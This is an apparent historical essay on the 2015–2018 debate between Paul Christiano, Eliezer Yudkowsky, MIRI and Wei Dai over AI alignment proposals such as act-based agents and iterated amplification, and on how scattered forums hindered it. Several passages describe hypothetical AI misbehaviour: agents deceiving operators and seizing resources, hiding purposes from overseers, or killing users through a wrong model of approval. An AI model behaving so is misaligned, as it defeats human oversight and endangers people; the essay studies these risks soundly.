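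Readers expect an encyclopedia page to contain settled knowledge, but Yudkowsky used Arbital pages to argue his side of open questions. He could also revise them whenever he liked. Christiano's objection to the Orthogonality Thesis quotes the phrase "arbitrarily powerful", but the surviving page opens with a statement that says "arbitrarily intelligent" and later separates the weak form of the thesis from the strong one with some care. A newcomer who reads the page and then the comment may think Christiano was confused.

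## One disagreement followed from site to site, 2015 to 2018

The paperclip exchange was a side issue, as Christiano said at the time. His main argument with MIRI was about how anyone could build an aligned AI at all, and over about three years it moved between his blog, Arbital, MIRI's forum and LessWrong. In March 2018 he offered money for good objections to his plan in *Prize for probable problems* (2018). Two months later Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published a long criticism of the plan with Christiano's answers printed between the paragraphs. By then there had been enough exchanges for a reader to need a guide, and Rice (2018), in *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano*, supplied one. These were the main moves:

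| Date | Site | Move | Who could reply there | Did a reply come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Christiano's blog, with a copy on Arbital | Christiano proposes act-based agents | Anyone on Medium; invited users on Arbital | Yes, from Yudkowsky and others |
| 2015–16 | Arbital | Christiano and Yudkowsky argue about "genies" | Invited users | Yes, over several rounds |
| February 2016 | Christiano's blog | Christiano publishes ALBA, a scheme for building aligned AI in stages | Anyone on Medium | Yes, from Dai on the blog and from Taylor a year later on MIRI's forum |
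| January 2017 | Agent Foundations Forum | Taylor compares the two sides | Members; other people through links that members had to approve | Yes, at length from Christiano and Dai |
| March 2018 | LessWrong | Christiano offers prizes for objections | Anyone with an account | Yes, and he paid for the best ones |
| May 2018 | MIRI's blog and LessWrong | Yudkowsky criticizes the scheme | Anyone with a LessWrong account | Yes, from Christiano in the essay itself |

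### A machine that asks what to do next

If engineers tell a very capable AI to make human life go well, they have to get the meaning of "well" right at the start, because the AI may keep pursuing it even if they later change their minds. Christiano wanted to ask much less of the AI. His act-based agents (he credited Yudkowsky with the name) aim only to do what their user would want them to do next. The approval-directed agents he had introduced on MIRI's forum were one version. Other versions did what the user would tell them to do, or what the user would prefer them to do.

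He illustrated the idea with chess. A player has preferences about the next move (castling looks good), about its consequences (keeping the bishop), about the result of the game, and eventually about living a fulfilling life. Act-based agents focus on the preferences near the start of that list, which Christiano called "narrow". He said he wasn't sure exactly what "narrow" meant or which differences mattered. Readers had trouble with the word too, and some later settled on "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what the user would want done next after thinking about it for a long time.

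Such an agent was appealing because it could misunderstand people quite badly and still be safe. Even a vague idea of human beings is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. Christiano pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as a point inside a massive crater. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and not manipulate the answer, so it will eventually reach the right interpretation.

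The drawback was that an act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thought people could keep up if other act-based agents advised them and they could spend days considering a decision a machine had made in seconds. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when all current thinking about AI would be obsolete anyway.

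Yudkowsky doubted that the crater was so wide, and Christiano summarized his objection in a comment under the Arbital copy of the essay. A program that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, get the quantity wrong, and kill its users because that would maximize it. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a human would approve. Ryan Carey, also commenting, thought that actions similar to the ones people normally take might well be safe, but that an agent searching for the best possible action could still find something catastrophic. His comment identified a real weakness, because a hard search tends to find actions unlike any in the predictor's training examples.

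### Genies and barrels

Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued on Arbital about "genies", AIs that carry out one limited order at a time and check with a human along the way. Christiano suggested turning a genie into a "pseudo-genie", which usually predicts what the human would answer and acts on the prediction, but occasionally asks. He claimed that this could cause a catastrophe only if a prediction was wrong or the original genie would have caused one too. He made the stronger claim that, if the human behaves sensibly, a wrong prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause a catastrophe.

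Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weaker claim, but he thought the stronger one depended on who found the mistake obvious. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. To the human this is a stupid mistake, but the AI's guess was reasonable given what it had seen. His other example was an important remark that a human would make about once in a hundred rounds. Predicting silence is reasonable in any single round, but doing so for a hundred rounds could be catastrophic.

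By the end, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a genie that worked well with human involvement could work with much less if it predicted people accurately enough. They disagreed about how hard it was to make such predictions. Christiano expected most mistakes about people to be regrettable but harmless, like mistakes about anything else. Yudkowsky thought it might be far harder to get a machine to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society than to get a cautious genie to make a burrito without side effects.

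This was the middle grade of resolution, agreement on the crux, but it covered only what Christiano called "one step of ten" in his approach. They disagreed about what caused the rest of the dispute. Yudkowsky guessed the cause was that he saw alignment as something like building a space shuttle, where one faulty seal destroys everything, and that Christiano didn't share his sense that minor-seeming flaws add up to "automatic death". Christiano accepted that they differed about the chances of disaster, but thought their practical disagreements were more likely to come from different approaches to research.

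Arbital's clumsy comment system doesn't seem to have hurt this exchange much. Both men could post and were patient, and Yudkowsky apologized in case he seemed obstinate. The site caused more trouble for people who later wanted to find out what they had said.

### Amplify, train, repeat

An agent that relies on its user's judgment needs a user whose judgment improves as the agent does. Christiano's ALBA proposal of February 2016 was an attempt to arrange this, and by 2018 he had developed it into iterated amplification. In simplified form, it works like this:

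1. Start with a human, H, and a simple AI assistant, A₀.
2. Give H many copies of the assistant. H divides a hard question into easier ones, hands them out and combines the answers. This is the amplification step, and it produces a team that is slow and expensive but more capable than H alone.
3. Train a new assistant, A₁, to do what the whole team does, only faster. This is the distillation step.
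4. Give H copies of A₁ and repeat.

In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). If A₀ is aligned, and neither amplification nor distillation introduces a harmful aim, then every later assistant is aligned too. The argument is an induction, so it fails if either step goes wrong even once.

The scheme also has to be affordable. A person might spend a whole day checking a decision that the AI made in one second, but only for a small fraction of decisions. If someone spends eight hours on one decision in every million, the checking takes about 3% as much time as the AI's work. That is enough only if the AI learns robustly from the few decisions that people check, and Christiano had no finished method for this. (One theoretical model comes close. In "knows what it knows" learning, a program either gives a good answer or admits that it doesn't know and asks. It is too inefficient for practical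 use.)

Until 2017, anyone who wanted to compare this plan properly with MIRI's approach had to assemble the two positions from several sites.

### Taylor's eighteen intuitions

In January 2017, Taylor wrote a post on MIRI's forum about the "Paul-MIRI disagreement". She put "MIRI" in quotation marks because people there had differing views, and used it to mean the outlook that Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares largely shared. She listed eighteen intuitions because she thought it would be easier to agree on how compelling each one was on its own than on whether a whole research program was worthwhile. She warned that a reader who found an intuition logical but not compelling might not have that intuition.

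By her account, both sides shared four of them:

- A highly intelligent agent can have a silly goal, and one found by random search will have values far from human ones.
- Very advanced agents will by default gather resources and deceive their operators.
- For most goals that seem useful, the highest-scoring outcome is weird, in a way that is bad for people.
- Patching one failure usually leads the system to another unintended solution.

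Taylor's list shows that Christiano and MIRI had the same basic fears about what a powerful AI might do but differed about what to do next. An outsider could easily have thought Christiano was simply less worried than MIRI.

Taylor listed six intuitions supporting MIRI's approach, and Soares confirmed that they were similar to some of his main ones. They start from how people escape confusion, for example about free will. She thought most discussions of free will went in circles, and that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had resolved much of the confusion by asking what kind of mental process would make a person feel free. MIRI hoped to do the same for intelligence. Someone who trains a neural network to guess whether mathematical statements are true may get good guesses, but the puzzle of how to reason under logical uncertainty remains, hidden inside the network.

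Understanding would also give people a reason to trust the machine. A program that plays a board game by minimax evaluates each move against the opponent's best reply and picks the one with the best outcome. A human player can follow that reasoning and recognize it as an idealized version of their own. If engineers could describe all of intelligence this way, they could explain why their AI did what it did. MIRI's researchers found it hard to imagine what else could justify calling an AI aligned.

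Taylor attributed the other eight intuitions to Christiano. In Christiano's experience of technical research, a problem usually either has a solution or is impossible for a good reason. For example, no one can guarantee that a program trained on one kind of data will behave well on a clearly different kind, because the training data can't distinguish a program that will from one that won't. He therefore preferred to attack alignment directly, by proposing solutions and trying to prove that they couldn't work. Such a proof would be useful too, because it could convince AI developers that they needed to coordinate. Taylor thought this method made Christiano look more optimistic than he was.

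He also doubted that MIRI's problems were part of the problem that mattered. People want things without having a complete theory of decision-making, so a machine might be able to help them without one. The details of good reasoning might also turn out to be as messy as biology. AI researchers had often tried to write down idealized rules of thought, but programs that learned their own rules had frequently done better.

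Christiano gave his own version of MIRI's case in a long comment. He wrote that a plan that "just" needs a machine to predict people may be no simpler, because predicting an intelligent agent probably takes something that itself plans toward goals. If nobody builds the planning in deliberately, a search for good predictors will produce it anyway, and nobody will know how it works. He thought most of this was right, but didn't accept MIRI's conclusions about research. He thought an AI that deferred to people could use a flawed decision theory for a while and let them correct it, and that researchers should first try to align the methods they already had. He said he would be most interested in Yudkowsky's response. The reply came from someone else, who had missed the comment at first and agreed that it identified some of the major disagreements.

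### How much the two sides had converged

Taylor thought the most important intuition was that simple rules of reasoning carry over to questions nobody can check quickly. She called a task a "learning problem" if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks' work. Many important questions can't be scored that quickly. But astronomers use habits of reasoning that people developed closer to home to make predictions about galaxies nobody can visit, so some rules must carry over.

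This is dangerous as well as useful. A search for a short program that does well on many different tasks might find one that simulates a whole universe, waits for a civilization to evolve in it, and gives that civilization the tasks. The inhabitants would probably do them very well, and might pursue their own goals once people relied on the answers. The example is far-fetched, but anyone who wants an aligned AI to compete with one found this way has to explain how the aligned one acquires equally good rules.

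Taylor reported that Christiano mostly agreed about this and favored agent foundations work on the problem. She called the convergence "a great deal of progress in the overall disagreement", and hoped that MIRI-style theory might find a method in principle and that something like ALBA might turn it into a practical system. But she said she didn't quite understand Christiano's approach to the question, and that his research on it would differ significantly from MIRI's existing agenda. The two sides had agreed that the problem mattered, but they had not agreed on a crux.

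Her wording of this intuition wasn't clear to everyone either. One commenter asked what it meant and whether it described something good or bad. (His quotation doesn't match the surviving post, so Taylor seems to have revised it.) Another commenter thought "messy" and "principled" were a false choice, since researchers would need a precise theory of any system before they could call it safe. The reply agreed, and added that it was "not obvious where the actual disagreement is". It suggested that the disagreement might instead be about whether the people who eventually succeeded would do so by aligning ordinary AI methods or by inventing their own.

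Taylor's post easily reached the lowest grade, because newcomers could now read what each side believed and why. MIRI's forum was a suitable place for it, since Christiano could correct her there. But her understanding came from outside the forum, through "a lot of conversations" for which she thanked Christiano, Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

### Dai disagrees with everyone

Dai wrote in the comments that Christiano and MIRI differed on two scales, and that he was more pessimistic than either of them on both.

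One question was how much help people need to work out what they really value, which includes solving philosophical problems such as the nature of consciousness. Dai coined the phrase "metaphilosophical paternalism" for it. He associated MIRI with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's older idea of an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. On this view, people need a lot of support, which is hard to provide but probably not impossible. Christiano had once imagined a person thinking in a fairly safe simulated environment, but Dai wrote that Christiano's newer plans would require people to judge possibly hostile messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure. Dai thought that almost nobody understood how philosophical progress worked. When people can't check their ideas by experiment or proof, their views tend to diverge, as they do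 on politics and religion.

Christiano, MIRI and Dai also disagreed about how well aligned AI could compete with unaligned AI. Christiano hoped that aligned AI built with the same techniques could match it, and MIRI hoped to beat it. Dai expected alignment to make AI less competitive at every stage, from design to security. On security, for example, an AI with a simple goal has less to protect than one whose goal depends on a person who could be deceived.

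Dai wasn't sure that he was describing Christiano's current position. Christiano had recently told him on the blog that he had "become more pessimistic" after more careful thought and might have to reconsider the situation more broadly. Dai quoted this on the forum and wondered how much of the plan was now in doubt. Christiano explained that he had been talking about one kind of algorithm, which builds a model of a person and then searches for whatever the model rates best, such as the best translation of a sentence. This is one of the clearer cases where the venue mattered, because a forum reader who had seen only the quotation might have thought Christiano was giving up, and a single comment in the same thread was enough to show that he meant something narrower.

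Dai had also misremembered MIRI's plan. Someone replied that Yudkowsky no longer wanted to start with CEV and now favored making the first very capable AI a "task AGI", a system that carries out limited tasks. Dai said he had noticed this and then forgotten it. He didn't think Yudkowsky had written down why he changed his mind or how he meant to use such a system. If the plan was to gain time and work on CEV at leisure, Dai might disagree with MIRI much less than he had thought.

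Yudkowsky had given part of the reason on Arbital. During the argument about genies, he wrote that avoiding unnecessary side effects would probably be a lot easier to specify than the whole of human value. This was in a comment deep in another discussion, and even a researcher who followed the field closely could evidently miss it or fail to connect it with the change of plan. But he didn't explain there how anyone would use the system, and better links couldn't have led readers to an explanation that nobody had written down. Someone who joined Taylor's thread late offered something like the missing plan, saying that his own strategy was to build the minimum AI that could stabilize the world situation, and then "buy a whole lot of time".

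### People in a box

Taylor suggested a thought experiment to find out what worried Dai. An AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can while keeping them safe, and after a hundred years asks them what to do next. If they aren't ready, they can take another hundred years.

Dai thought the box would be hard to defend. An AI can copy itself or move to safer hardware, but the people in the box can't, and one manipulative message might corrupt them. He also expected AIs to merge into more efficient coalitions, and an AI that had to wait for its humans to finish thinking might get left behind or accept a bad deal. Christiano thought the AI only needed to understand what it meant to protect the people and leave them in control, not to solve philosophy. He suggested that two parties with equal power could combine their resources and later toss a coin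 for control. Dai pointed out that this is much worse for someone who would be nearly satisfied with half the universe, because they would risk losing everything to gain little.

They made more progress when Christiano put his argument into probabilities. Let P₁ be the chance that humanity learns to coordinate before AI arrives that would be catastrophic if unaligned, and P₂ the chance that it does so before the next great danger, whether a destructive technology or a philosophical mistake. If there is no later danger, solving alignment saves the future in every case where coordination would have come too late, so it is worth 1 − P₁. If there is one, solving alignment helps only when people learn to coordinate between the arrival of AI and that danger, so it is worth P₂ − P₁. If P₁ is 20% and P₂ is 60%, for example, the later danger lowers the value of alignment research from 0.8 to 0.4.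 Christiano argued that Dai's worries could reduce this value by no more than about half, because he thought that if humanity survived the arrival of AI, it would have at least an even chance of learning to coordinate in time.

Dai thought this chance "seems really high". Any AI, aligned or not, might help prevent a destructive technology, but he expected unaligned AIs to exploit philosophical confusion because it would slow down only their aligned competitors. He and Christiano, neither of whom worked for MIRI, had found a quantity they disagreed about and a reason for the difference. This was the closest the thread came to a shared crux.

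Dai also got Christiano to state his aim more precisely. Christiano had said he wanted a way to turn any AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of extra work. Dai thought this was obviously impossible, and Christiano conceded that the aim was too strong. He now wanted a recipe for each line of AI research that required extra work, but where that work grew more slowly than the work of the research itself. He expected some lines of research to have no such recipe, and admitted that the translation example might be an obstacle he couldn't overcome.

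MIRI's posting rules did no obvious harm to this discussion, because both men could post freely. But Dai had noticed how little public discussion Christiano's ideas got, and had asked MIRI to invite him to any future workshops about them, "in case most of the discussions are happening offline."

### Yudkowsky's criticism

In much of his 2018 essay, Yudkowsky responded to things Christiano had said in conversation, and he warned that he might have misunderstood them. He wrote most of it on March 16, just after Christiano had offered his prizes. MIRI posted the essay on both its own blog and LessWrong.

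Yudkowsky's general complaint was that Christiano's answer to one difficulty always seemed to make another worse, and he couldn't find one version of the scheme that dealt with them all. The amplification step troubled him most. He imagined a huge organization in which each worker lives for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how it could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that nobody can explain without calculus. Perhaps the workers could follow rules that added up to a clever machine, but then none of them would know what the machine was doing, and their good intentions wouldn't affect it. He compared this with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a rulebook, and pointed out that the man can't use the system to order the food he likes.

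Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned system. He thought a system becomes misaligned when something in it searches for harmful results, and he hoped to combine the parts without creating such a search. That left the question of whether people could divide hard intellectual work into small pieces, which he proposed to test by experiment.

Christiano had already awarded Dai $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for a related objection, a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. A worker who sees only a fragment of a problem may not be able to tell whether his answer helps keep the whole system under human control. The prize was also meant to address the shortage of public criticism, and it did more about that than changing websites alone could have done.

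Yudkowsky's other main objection was that people training a program can test whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send hidden phone signals. Christiano's scheme excited him because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem. But he argued that playing Go exactly like a particular master is harder than beating him. He thought perfect imitation of a person would likewise take an extremely powerful AI, which somebody would have to align first.

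Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer look inside the system for hidden purposes, and to search for situations where it might behave badly. Yudkowsky had suspected that Christiano would settle for less than perfection. Even so, after years of public essays and long private talks, the feature Yudkowsky admired most in Christiano's proposal was perfect imitation, which Christiano didn't expect to achieve.

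They had a similar misunderstanding about predictors. Christiano had once suggested training a million of them, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and comparing their predictions with what real people did. Yudkowsky tried to work out the cost. A dishonest predictor might shift only a millionth of its probability onto harmful messages, so it would look almost as accurate as an honest one:

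- After one million tests, the odds against it would have changed by a factor of only about 2.7, since (1 − 10⁻⁶) multiplied by itself a million times is about 1/2.7.
- After seven million tests, the factor would be about 1,100.
- Some of the million predictors could gain an early lead through lucky bets, so he doubled the number to fourteen million.

Each test required a person to think for a day, so the total comes to about 38,000 years of human thought. Christiano believed that a cleverer method would need far fewer tests, but since their conversation he had become pessimistic about the whole idea and now preferred other techniques. This change of mind counts as the highest grade of resolution, but readers learned of it only when Yudkowsky publicly criticized the version Christiano had abandoned.

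### What the essay settled

Yudkowsky described his technical arguments as "collectively something like a crux", and listed what would make him take a practical interest in the scheme. Among other things, imperfect imitations would have to stay good and combine into something capable, and the method would have to run perhaps 20 times slower than unsafe AI, not a million times. Christiano was stricter about speed and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless. He also said he would largely give up if convinced that either overseeing such systems or making them reliable was impossible.

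Each man had now said in public what would change his mind, which the two sides had never done for the scheme as a whole. Their lists only partly overlapped, and they still disagreed about the alternative. Christiano thought work on decision theory and logical uncertainty was a way of "procrastinating on the key difficulties", because the same problems would come back later. Yudkowsky didn't answer that in the essay, but he admitted that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that worked to align an advanced AI, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

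The venue helped here because readers could see each objection and its answer together, without following links or guessing which version of the plan was current. One LessWrong user later said the exchange was maybe the first actual conversation about Christiano's work he had seen between people who deeply disagreed. The argument about genies and Taylor's thread had both been public for more than a year, so he had apparently either missed them or not thought of them as conversations of that kind. Another user was glad to see Yudkowsky's writing on LessWrong because his Facebook posts were so hard to find again.

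A short summary posted in the comments also caused trouble. It was by Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, and it described Christiano's position as there being "no optimization pressure to be unaligned". A reader called this self-delusion and said it was why he didn't trust Christiano not to destroy the world. Christiano replied that removing the pressure was his goal, not something he claimed to have achieved, and anyone could check this in the essay above.

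Another reader approached Yudkowsky's main objection differently, doubting that small tasks could replace a year of work by one excellent scientist. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, each working for a week in turn, could match one scientist working for a year. The reader decided that they probably could, but he was more skeptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, because nobody would have time to understand the others' work. The argument had narrowed from whether thought can be divided up to how much one person needs to keep in mind.

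Christiano thought people could learn to split up even problems like Yudkowsky's neural network example, and hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, someone asked in the thread whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano said they hadn't, and that his group was making reasonable progress on easier problems, but much more slowly than he had hoped. He invited the questioner to check again in a year.

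## What the scattering cost readers, and the call for one shared place, 2016 to 2018

Christiano and Yudkowsky could ask each other what they meant, but most people who followed their argument could only read it. On LessWrong, readers far outnumbered writers. In one survey of the site's users, 77% of respondents had never posted a comment. One user found that at least 135 logged-in people had read an obscure comment with a score of two.

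Both figures come from the discussion under an essay that Anna Salamon (2016) posted when LessWrong was near its low point, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. Salamon ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning. She argued as follows:

1. The world faces a "deadly puzzle" and needs exceptionally good thinking to survive it.
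2. LessWrong's readers and the effective altruists have a real chance of helping, and their record so far partly supports this.
3. To help, they have to think together in a way that accumulates, about technical problems in AI safety and about everything surrounding them.
4. Thinking accumulates better in a single conversation than among people who occasionally take inspiration from one another. In a conversation, people share terms and build on arguments that the group accepts as probably right. When someone points out an error, the others either take it into account or reply.
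5. A conversation works much better if there is a body of writing that everyone in it can assume the others have read.
6. LessWrong used to provide this, and nothing had replaced it.

A reader can reject the first two premises and still accept the rest, which would apply to any group of researchers. Biologists publish in many journals, but they can assume that their colleagues know what is in the textbooks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the closest thing alignment had to a textbook, and it came out in 2014, before most of Christiano's proposals.

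Salamon also wanted readers to enforce the rule about errors. If a writer on the site she had in mind ignored a well-known objection, other people would point it out, so the critic wouldn't have to keep repeating it.

### Whether good ideas spread anyway

Elo, a user who had worked on fixing LessWrong, thought a single site was unnecessary. He pointed to "Crony Beliefs", a recent essay on a personal blog that everybody seemed to be discussing. He described the blogs and social media pages that people had moved to as a "mesh network" that passed good articles along.

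Salamon replied that she wasn't mainly worried about whether an essay spread. Suppose p is the chance that a given reader has read it. Before a writer can build on the essay, the reader must have read it (p), the writer must know this (about p²), and it must be true of enough of the audience that the writer can leave out the explanation (perhaps p³). If p is 90%, p³ is about 73%, and a post that builds on three such essays has a 39% chance of finding the audience it needs. If p is 50%, that chance falls to 0.2%. Salamon admitted that she didn't know how to model this properly, and the calculation is too pessimistic, because someone who has read one of the essays has probably read the others. But it shows why a moderate loss of shared reading could force writers to explain everything from the beginning, as Taylor did two months later in her summary of the dispute between Christiano and MIRI.

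Another commenter noticed that newcomers who worked through LessWrong's archive would never read "Crony Beliefs", because the site had only a link to it. Readers also couldn't find it by searching LessWrong for an example they remembered, since the text was on another site.

### Why writers stayed away

Salamon thought that most of the benefit of posting on a shared site would go to people other than the poster, so a writer could agree with her whole argument and still stay on a private blog. Ryan Carey, who had earlier commented on act-based agents on Arbital, called this a tragedy of the commons and said that more people would post on LessWrong if they knew that others would. He thought people held back because LessWrong posts looked worse than Medium posts, were less likely to spread, drew harsher comments, and were taken less seriously by academics in machine learning and policy.

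Even copying a post to LessWrong could hurt the author's own blog. One blogger explained that a search engine might rank the LessWrong copy above the original and treat the blog as spam. Readers who expected to find everything good on LessWrong would also have little reason to visit the blog.

Salamon agreed that the site's appearance needed work. She worried less about how widely posts spread, because she thought most of them would benefit from a quiet audience that already knew the background. She called the low regard among academics a bad sign, but didn't want to compromise the conversation to please outsiders.

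This was a serious problem for alignment. One commenter who worked in machine learning said that LessWrong's focus on AI risk and donations to MIRI was a bit too much like having missionaries at the door. If Christiano had moved his essays to LessWrong in 2016, he might have gained readers who knew MIRI's work but lost some who knew his methods.

Carey suggested that writers sign a list and move only once enough others, perhaps 200, had signed. Salamon preferred to start posting and build momentum. She pointed to recent posts by three writers, including two by Christiano. Christiano's posts were about lying and signaling rather than AI alignment.

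### The case against one place

Other commenters doubted that a single conversation was desirable. One suspected in-group bias and wanted strong evidence that the community was wise enough to justify its members talking to each other at the expense of reading everyone else. Someone answered that economists mostly cite other economists, and economics has survived. Another commenter replied that the Austrian School, a small and rather separate school of economics, was a less reassuring example. A third person thought LessWrong had basically ignored Philip Tetlock's latest research on forecasting, treating it as just a good book that someone had once reviewed.

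This objection limits what Salamon could expect from her plan. People who all read the same essays can catch one another's mistakes faster, but they may also share mistakes that none of them is likely to notice. Dai was useful to both Christiano and MIRI partly because he accepted neither side's assumptions.

A blogger who had helped start a new group blog objected that a single source leaves people nowhere to go if they dislike its editors' choices. He added that successful movements spread through thousands of voices in many places. Someone replied that complete decentralization makes it harder for newcomers to find things and for anyone to make progress, and that without shared prerequisites, people would be "stuck at conversation level 2 when we need to achieve level 10".

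LessWrong also had a recent example of the risks of having everyone in one place. A banned user kept returning under new names to vote down people he disliked. A former moderator said it took the user about ten seconds to make a new account. Moderators could ban each account but couldn't reverse its votes, and when this moderator asked for better access to the data, the volunteers who ran the software cited privacy. One person could not have done nearly as much damage on a network of separate blogs.

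One commenter wanted detailed discussions of personal productivity, the cost-effectiveness of charities and technical AI safety, but objected that one person couldn't keep up with all of them. He proposed a separate place for each topic and some way of finding its best material. Salamon accepted most of this. She proposed a core small enough for everybody to keep up with, and centers for particular topics, whose regulars would also read the core. The commenter replied that he wanted the centers on the same site as the core so that people could find them.

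### What outsiders ran into

A commenter on Salamon's essay had a friend who wanted to tell LessWrong's former readers about a book. The best advice available was to post on LessWrong, which few of them still read, and let the commenter spread the word. Without knowing someone in the community, the author would have had trouble even finding out whom to ask. The commenter, who counted as an insider, had often wanted to address the whole community but hadn't known how.

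Issa Rice, who compiled the guide to Yudkowsky's discussions with Christiano, had similar trouble getting an overview of the field. While deciding whether to work on AI safety, he kept hearing that it had only about 60 researchers, but nobody supplied a list. Rice explains in *Portfolio of Issa Rice* that he thought such a short list should be easy to make, so he built a website, AI Watch, to track the people, organizations and research agendas. He had also started the Cause Prioritization Wiki as a college freshman, because some organizations that compared ways of doing good published little of their reasoning, and he wanted a group to do the same work in public. He found it difficult to recruit contributors who would put in much work.

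Rice put his guides to the alignment discussions on this wiki. On February 28, 2018, he published *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai*, which covers subjects from decision theory and the foundations of ethics to corrigibility. Three weeks later he added a chronological list of discussions between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Rice compiled these lists as a volunteer, about four years after Christiano began writing publicly about alignment.

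Rice mainly included threads that Dai had started when he covered mailing lists in his *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, because finding Dai's substantial contributions to other people's threads would have taken much longer. He expected to miss some of them. Anyone trying to work out how an argument ended has the same problem, because the decisive point may be in a reply on someone else's page.

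Rice later asked basic questions on LessWrong about Christiano's plan. One was how iterated amplification exceeds human abilities, and another was how the various "iterative/recursive" approaches to alignment differ. He had already cataloged Christiano's discussions with two of his main critics, so he knew where to look. The answers were probably missing or not clear enough for a careful outsider.

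### A tenth of the discussion

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, posted an assessment of MIRI's research on the EA Forum. He was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially work on "learning to reason from humans", which included Christiano's approach. Dai made his estimate of a tenfold gap in online discussion in a reply to this post, judging only from what people had published.

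If a human overseer forbids an AI to use certain techniques because they might be dangerous, a critic can ask how the AI would keep up with a rival that uses them. Defenders of the approach then have to add an answer, which makes their case subtler and harder to follow. Dai thought MIRI had been through many more exchanges of this kind. MIRI's case could therefore look weaker than Christiano's partly because more people had tested it.

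Dai also worried about criticisms that people kept to themselves. When someone in the thread mentioned having objections but still expected the approach to be useful, Dai asked whether the objections were written down anywhere. He feared that each reader had thought of a different problem and decided it wasn't so bad, without knowing about all the others. If five readers each found a different flaw with a 20% chance of making the plan fail, each would give the plan an 80% chance of success, but if the flaws were independent, its real chance would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

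Christiano answered that his approach was closer to something concrete, which might more than make up for the smaller amount of discussion. Dai called this a fair point and wasn't sure how to weigh the two considerations. He suggested more discussion, for example at a workshop on Christiano's ideas, since it took little effort compared with the possible benefit.

They also disagreed about how the two research programs were related. Christiano thought that a solution to agent foundations would definitely solve the amplification step, but that the reverse wasn't true, so in this formal sense he had chosen the easier problem. Dai didn't see how the solution would carry over. The solution might be for an agent to search through every option for the one that scores highest on its utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The person in Christiano's scheme has no such function, so this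 wouldn't help them.

While rereading one of Christiano's essays from March 2016, Dai found notes in square brackets that Christiano had added later. Christiano wrote in them that, by the end of the year, the problem the essay treated as most serious no longer seemed so to him. He now doubted whether robust learning was possible. Another ingredient, meta-execution, seemed to him the furthest from existing machine learning, and it wasn't obvious that it would work either. Dai concluded that Christiano had come to think his whole approach was harder, and told Dewey so that Dewey could take this into account. A grantmaker comparing the two programs could easily have missed the change, since few people reread a year-old essay to check for added notes.

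MIRI's forum had an advantage here. When someone in the thread couldn't think of anybody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, Dai named eight other people who had posted on the forum, three of whom had since joined MIRI. He could not have made a similar list of defenders for Christiano's approach, because as far as he could tell only Christiano was working on it.

### Finding, checking and answering

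A reader who wanted to follow this dispute had to find the arguments, learn whether anyone had answered them, and be able to answer them too. Scattering most clearly made the arguments hard to find, but this was also the easiest problem to fix, and one volunteer with a wiki fixed a good part of it. Putting everything on one site wouldn't have fixed it entirely. Dai found Christiano's bracketed notes only by chance, even though they were on Christiano's own blog, in the essay they corrected.

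Scattering made it harder to find out whether anyone had answered an objection. Suppose half of all objections have a written answer, and each answer is equally likely to be on any of four sites. A reader who searches one site and finds nothing should still think there is a 43% chance that an answer exists. To rule it out, the reader has to search all four. On a shared site with a working search function, one search would be enough.

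But readers couldn't search for an answer that somebody gave over lunch. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, encourages people to have non-sensitive conversations in public. His essay *Why I prefer public conversations*, which a commenter recommended to Salamon's readers, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he usually writes for everybody and declines to correspond with individuals, because writing to one person takes as much time as writing to thousands. Much of Yudkowsky's own argument with Christiano was private, though, so readers couldn't tell whether Christiano had never answered an objection or had answered it in person.

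MIRI's posting rules and Arbital's invitation system kept some people from answering, and nobody knows how many good objections were lost as a result. But these restrictions weren't why people at MIRI left criticisms of Christiano's plan unwritten, and they didn't hold Dai back either. Dai had trouble getting answers because only Christiano could argue the other side, and Christiano had limited time. In these cases, the shortage of written criticism and of people to respond to it seems to have mattered much more than the number of sites. At best, a shared forum might eventually attract a second defender of Christiano's approach.

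### A rebuilt site, a newsletter and some guides

At first, people who wanted to revive LessWrong argued about repairs. The site ran on a modified copy of an early version of Reddit's software. In the discussion of Salamon's essay, one estimate of the cost was about $10,000, for 100 hours of a programmer's time, and another was $100,000 or more. A volunteer programmer said that after four to six hours he was still working out how the code fitted together. He expected his first trivial change to take another 10 to 15 hours, and stopped.

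Nobody seemed to be in charge, either. Some people felt entitled to redesign the site and others to spend money on it, but nobody felt entitled to do both. Salamon proposed giving one moderator, known as Vaniver, authority over the rules, features and fundraising, and about a dozen people agreed.

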